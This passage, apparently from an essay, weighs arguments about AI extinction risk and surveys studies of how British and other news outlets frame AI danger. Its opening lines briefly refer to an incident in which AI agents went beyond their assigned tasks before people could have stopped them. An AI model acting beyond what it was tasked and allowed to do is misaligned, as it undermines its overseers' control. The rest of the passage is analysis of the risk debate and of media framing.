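The incident is evidence that a developer can fail to keep its systems within their tasks, a premise of Hawking's argument. It isn't evidence that a far more capable system would escape every attempt to control it, because the agents were not superintelligent and, by Ball's account, people could have stopped them.

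### Talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2016 the critic in The Conversation argued that the industry had its own reasons to like stories of doom. Technology leaders were flattered to think that their work could end history, whether by destroying humanity or by making it immortal, and an "existential threat" brought researchers generous funding and a chance to mix with the technology elite. The critic wrote that the real dangers were economic and social. AI would leave many people without jobs, and people might stop looking after one another as machines replaced healthcare workers. The critic preferred a House of Commons committee's focus on economic, social and ethical questions, and argued that anyone worried about humanity's future should focus on climate change and weapons of mass destruction.

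These motives may well exist, but a warning can be true even if someone profits from it. The objection also fits Hawking poorly, since most of the dangers in his launch speech were social and political. The critic also made a bold forecast, that "machines may be better at every possible job". Such machines would go well beyond the refined 1980s methods described earlier in the same article, and it would be odd to worry about their effect on wages but not about whether people could control them.

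Muehlhauser gave a partial reply in a 2014 article for the World Economic Forum, saying that few resources were going into the subject. He conceded that his arguments did not establish a serious threat. He said the study of AI risk might be where research on ozone-damaging chemicals was in 1980, shortly before the world dealt with the problem, or where climate science was in 1975, when a few scientists had only an initial case. He thought more research was the way to find out.

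Ball took up the sceptical case again in the autumn of 2026, after a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, left the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Ball accepts that both men were sincere but complains that no one asked how Hubinger arrived at the number, which to him "seems plucked out of thin air". He is equally critical of optimists such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

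Ball would rather have urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks claims about extinction may create a smokescreen for such harms, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball suggests that alarm may even help sell the technology, since anything that could end civilisation must be powerful. The smokescreen effect is plausible, but neither Ball nor the 2016 critic offers concrete evidence of it, such as a law that stalled because politicians were focused on extinction.

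Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He thinks the real counter-argument concerns framing, not probabilities. The history doesn't support his claim about the industry very well. Solomonoff's version of the warning dates from 1967, and Ball himself names Bostrom's book and Hawking's "regular prophecies" as earlier sources, though neither man ran an AI company.

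Ball is more persuasive on expertise. Knowing how to build an AI system doesn't qualify someone to predict what it will do to civilisation, and Muehlhauser had said much the same about his survey. But if the builders' estimates are unreliable, the true risk could be higher or lower than they think.

The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, started from that uncertainty. He had always been more anxious about climate change, but in September 2026 he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced that he was leaving mathematical research immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours. Gowers wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by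 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The multiplication is correct, but the 0.1% is only a supposition, and Ball could fairly ask where it came from.

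## What studies of press coverage show

Ball complains that the AI industry has imposed its story on everyone else. This is partly a claim about the press, and researchers can check that part by counting whom newspapers quote. They study framing, which is the choice of sources, comparisons and emphasis through which journalists suggest how to understand an issue. Two reports of Hawking's launch speech could quote him accurately but leave different impressions if one opened with the eradication of disease and the other with a machine that has a will of its own.

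### How researchers measure framing

Researchers usually build a sample by searching a newspaper database or the web for terms such as "AI" over a fixed period, then removing duplicates and articles that match the search only by accident. Where they search affects the result. A sample of free websites, for instance, leaves out newspapers that charge for access.

Researchers then code the articles, sorting them into categories by written rules. A coder might record what prompted each story, where each source works and which risks it mentions. Two people often code some of the same articles separately to measure how closely they agree. Coding shows how common something is, but it can treat very different articles alike. For example, an article that quotes a chief executive to contradict him and one that accepts what he says each add one to the count of industry sources.

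A researcher can tell those two articles apart by close reading, which means examining a small number of articles for their wording, their comparisons, and whom the writer quotes or leaves out. But another reader may see something different, and a handful of articles can't show what is typical. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) reviewed earlier work in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* and found this trade-off throughout. The detailed studies they cite covered 40 to 136 articles, while the largest count covered 9,914.

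### Industry sources in 2018

The main British study is Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, a factsheet published in December 2018 by the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford. They examined eight months of that year's AI coverage in six mainstream outlets, including the Guardian, and combined counts with a closer reading of the texts.

Nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, announcement or initiative. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. Of the unique sources in the coverage, 33% came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was almost twice the share from academia and six times the share from government, which puts academics at about 17% and government at 5 or 6%. The Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence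 dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gives the 33% as a share of articles rather than of sources. Nielsen's later essay, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, confirms that the team counted sources.

Brennen and Nielsen also concluded that journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best answer to a problem, from cancer to coffee delivery. But coverage that relies on industry can still be alarming. Musk, who came up in 12% of the articles, was both a technology entrepreneur and one of the best-known people to warn about AI. A coder would class an article that quoted only his warnings as industry-led.

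The right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, including automation, investment and national security, while the left-leaning ones emphasised ethics, including discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. Two of Sample's known articles from 2017, on fair and accountable AI and on the "ethical black box", cover subjects that suit a left-leaning paper. But two articles are too few to show a pattern, and a science editor at any paper might have chosen the same subjects.

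Brennen and Nielsen wrote a companion paper with Philip Howard, *What to expect when you're expecting robots* (2022), about how British news builds expectations of AI. In a close reading of news texts, they identified two techniques, choosing sources and offering comparisons. They argue that through these techniques news outlets create the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", defined as "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem".

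Someone who reads about a champion Go program one week and a cancer detector the next, both called AI, may come to think of AI as one thing that can do both, even though neither is general AI. That could make the machine Hawking warned about seem closer than it was in 2014. An analysis of news texts can't establish that readers drew this conclusion.

Nielsen's essay addresses the opposite complaint, common among technologists, that the press is obsessed with "killer robots". He grants that such articles exist but argues that most research suggests otherwise. He cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", and a Canadian report, which found that journalists treated AI more as business news than as science. This is good evidence about coverage as a whole, but it doesn't establish how newspapers treated Hawking,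 because a newspaper could print fifty friendly product stories and one frightening article about extinction and its coverage would still be friendly on average.

### Extinction in the news after ChatGPT

Horváthová (2025) studied the story that AI could cause human extinction in her master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*. She searched a database of British newspapers for the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. She found 423 articles and judged 196 of them, from 33 newspapers, to be relevant. Most mentioned the danger only in passing. She chose five for close reading to cover a range of newspapers and opinions.

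The five articles have little in common. The Daily Mail's writer used words such as "sinister" and "monstrous" in a 2,040-word article. The Independent reported a statement by AI experts under a headline that compared AI with nuclear war. In the Guardian, the novelist Stephen Marche called talk of extinction a distraction and a form of advertising for technology companies. Two Oxford professors explained in The Times how people could contain AI, and a writer in Scotland's Herald briefly mentioned the existential threat before discussing Scottish industry.

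Horváthová found that the writers gave little space to how extinction might happen. They typically quoted an influential person on the danger, then moved on to topics such as jobs or competition with China. Only Marche really questioned the motives of those giving the warnings. All the sources were men. In his 2014 BBC interview, Hawking also said little about how extinction might happen.

Her wider conclusion that British news sensationalises the subject is harder to support from five articles, two of which argue against panic. She is open about her left-wing politics and her opposition to discussions of AI that focus on distant outcomes, and these views may affect some of her readings. When the professors in The Times wrote that AI "is already working with artists", she took this as a sign that they saw technology as an autonomous force, but it could equally be shorthand for artists using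 AI. Marche's article is an outside writer's opinion piece, so it does not show how the Guardian's reporters covered the subject.

Headlines may have been more alarming than their articles. Horváthová cites Roe and Perkins's study of British headlines from the first five months of 2023, in which "impending danger" was the most common theme, at 37%. Their sample differs from hers, so the findings are only loosely comparable, but the comparison is a reason to study headlines and articles separately.

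Ryazanov and colleagues measured how the language of AI coverage changed. They collected a year of articles, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after it, from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. Five of the sites were British, including the Guardian. The 5,846 articles contained 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, too many to code by hand, so the researchers used software to label the kind of situation each sentence described. For example, the verb "warn" marks a warning, and the software also identifies who is warning and about what. Linguists call these situations "semantic frames", which are much narrower than framing in the journalistic sense.

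The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. That increase may partly reflect the fact that the average article mentioned AI a third more often after the launch, which gave danger words more chances to appear. But danger-related labels also grew as a share of all labels, from 1.76% to 2.19%, so the tone did become more anxious.

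Two coders then read 400 of the danger-related sentences. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the new worry was about fraud and other misuse, and some was too vague to classify. Although the press became more worried about AI, the share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, the kind of machine Hawking had in mind, stayed at about 1.9%.

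In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) counted mentions of existential risk in 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and summarise the harms in the articles. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, 7.24% mentioned an existential risk, a category that included loss of control and AI with goals contrary to human interests. That is about 1,180 articles, or under 3% of the whole sample. Half of the articles about harm dealt with societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the articles from right-leaning outlets, 6.8% of those from left-leaning outlets and 9.0% of those from Europe.

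These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Two of the researchers agreed almost perfectly in sorting 1,060 harms by hand, but the model agreed with them much less, averaging 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team kept only the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases the researchers had identified. Still, only a very large error could make extinction a leading theme.

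*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a similar method on 31,252 articles from six countries, 12,385 of which reported harm. In the British articles about harm, the most common subject was malicious use of AI, at 38.0%, followed by social, economic and environmental damage, at 36.8%. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 21.2%.

The team compared political leanings only for American outlets. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles and 24.9% of left-leaning ones', an apparent reversal of the British pattern from 2018. But the category combined nearly opposite complaints, which became clear only from reading the articles. Right-leaning outlets complained that AI was biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones reported on algorithms that discriminated against mortgage applicants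 of colour. In Britain, the 2018 contrast may have faded, since the team notes that Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in the headlines they studied.

### Testing one reporter's framing

None of these studies can show how Sample framed a story in 2015 or 2016. Brennen and Nielsen's sample dates from 2018, and the others begin in 2022 and run past the launch of ChatGPT, after which the coverage changed. The studies also combine the work of many writers, and Ryazanov and colleagues' data leave out authors' names. The 2018 figures make it plausible that a Guardian article on AI from two years earlier relied on industry sources, but an average is weak evidence about any one article.

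Researchers can study individual reporters. Ryazanov and colleagues mention a study by Nguyen and Hekman, who found that the journalist Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in their sample from four American and British outlets. Testing how a reporter frames a subject would require more than counting articles.

A study of Sample's coverage would start with every article on AI under his name, taken from the Guardian's archive or a newspaper database, instead of the four or five that other writers happened to cite. The researcher would need to decide in advance what counts as an article on AI, and to match print and online versions to avoid counting any article twice.

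Coders would then record each source's employer and, separately, their view of the danger. Employer alone would not distinguish the sides in this dispute, because Hawking, Bostrom, Cohn and Tucker were all academics. They would also note how much space each person got and in what order they appeared. A sceptic in the second paragraph does more to balance a warning than one in the last, which many readers never reach. The coders would code headlines separately, and they should not know whose article they are reading.

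Where Sample reported on published work, such as Winfield's proposal or Harari's book, a coder could also compare his article with the original to see whether a "might" became a "will".

The test would also need a comparison group, ideally articles on the same events by Hern, Naughton and reporters at other papers. Without one, a researcher might credit a reporter with a choice that a press office had made. For example, headlines about Hawking's launch speech repeated a line that the University of Cambridge had already used in its own headline.

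Even a complete set of articles might be small. If it held only five, a single unusual one would shift any percentage by twenty points, so a study would have to rely mostly on close reading. Editors may also have cut or rearranged the articles before the Guardian printed them, and researchers would need drafts or the recollections of those involved to distinguish Sample's choices from the editors'.
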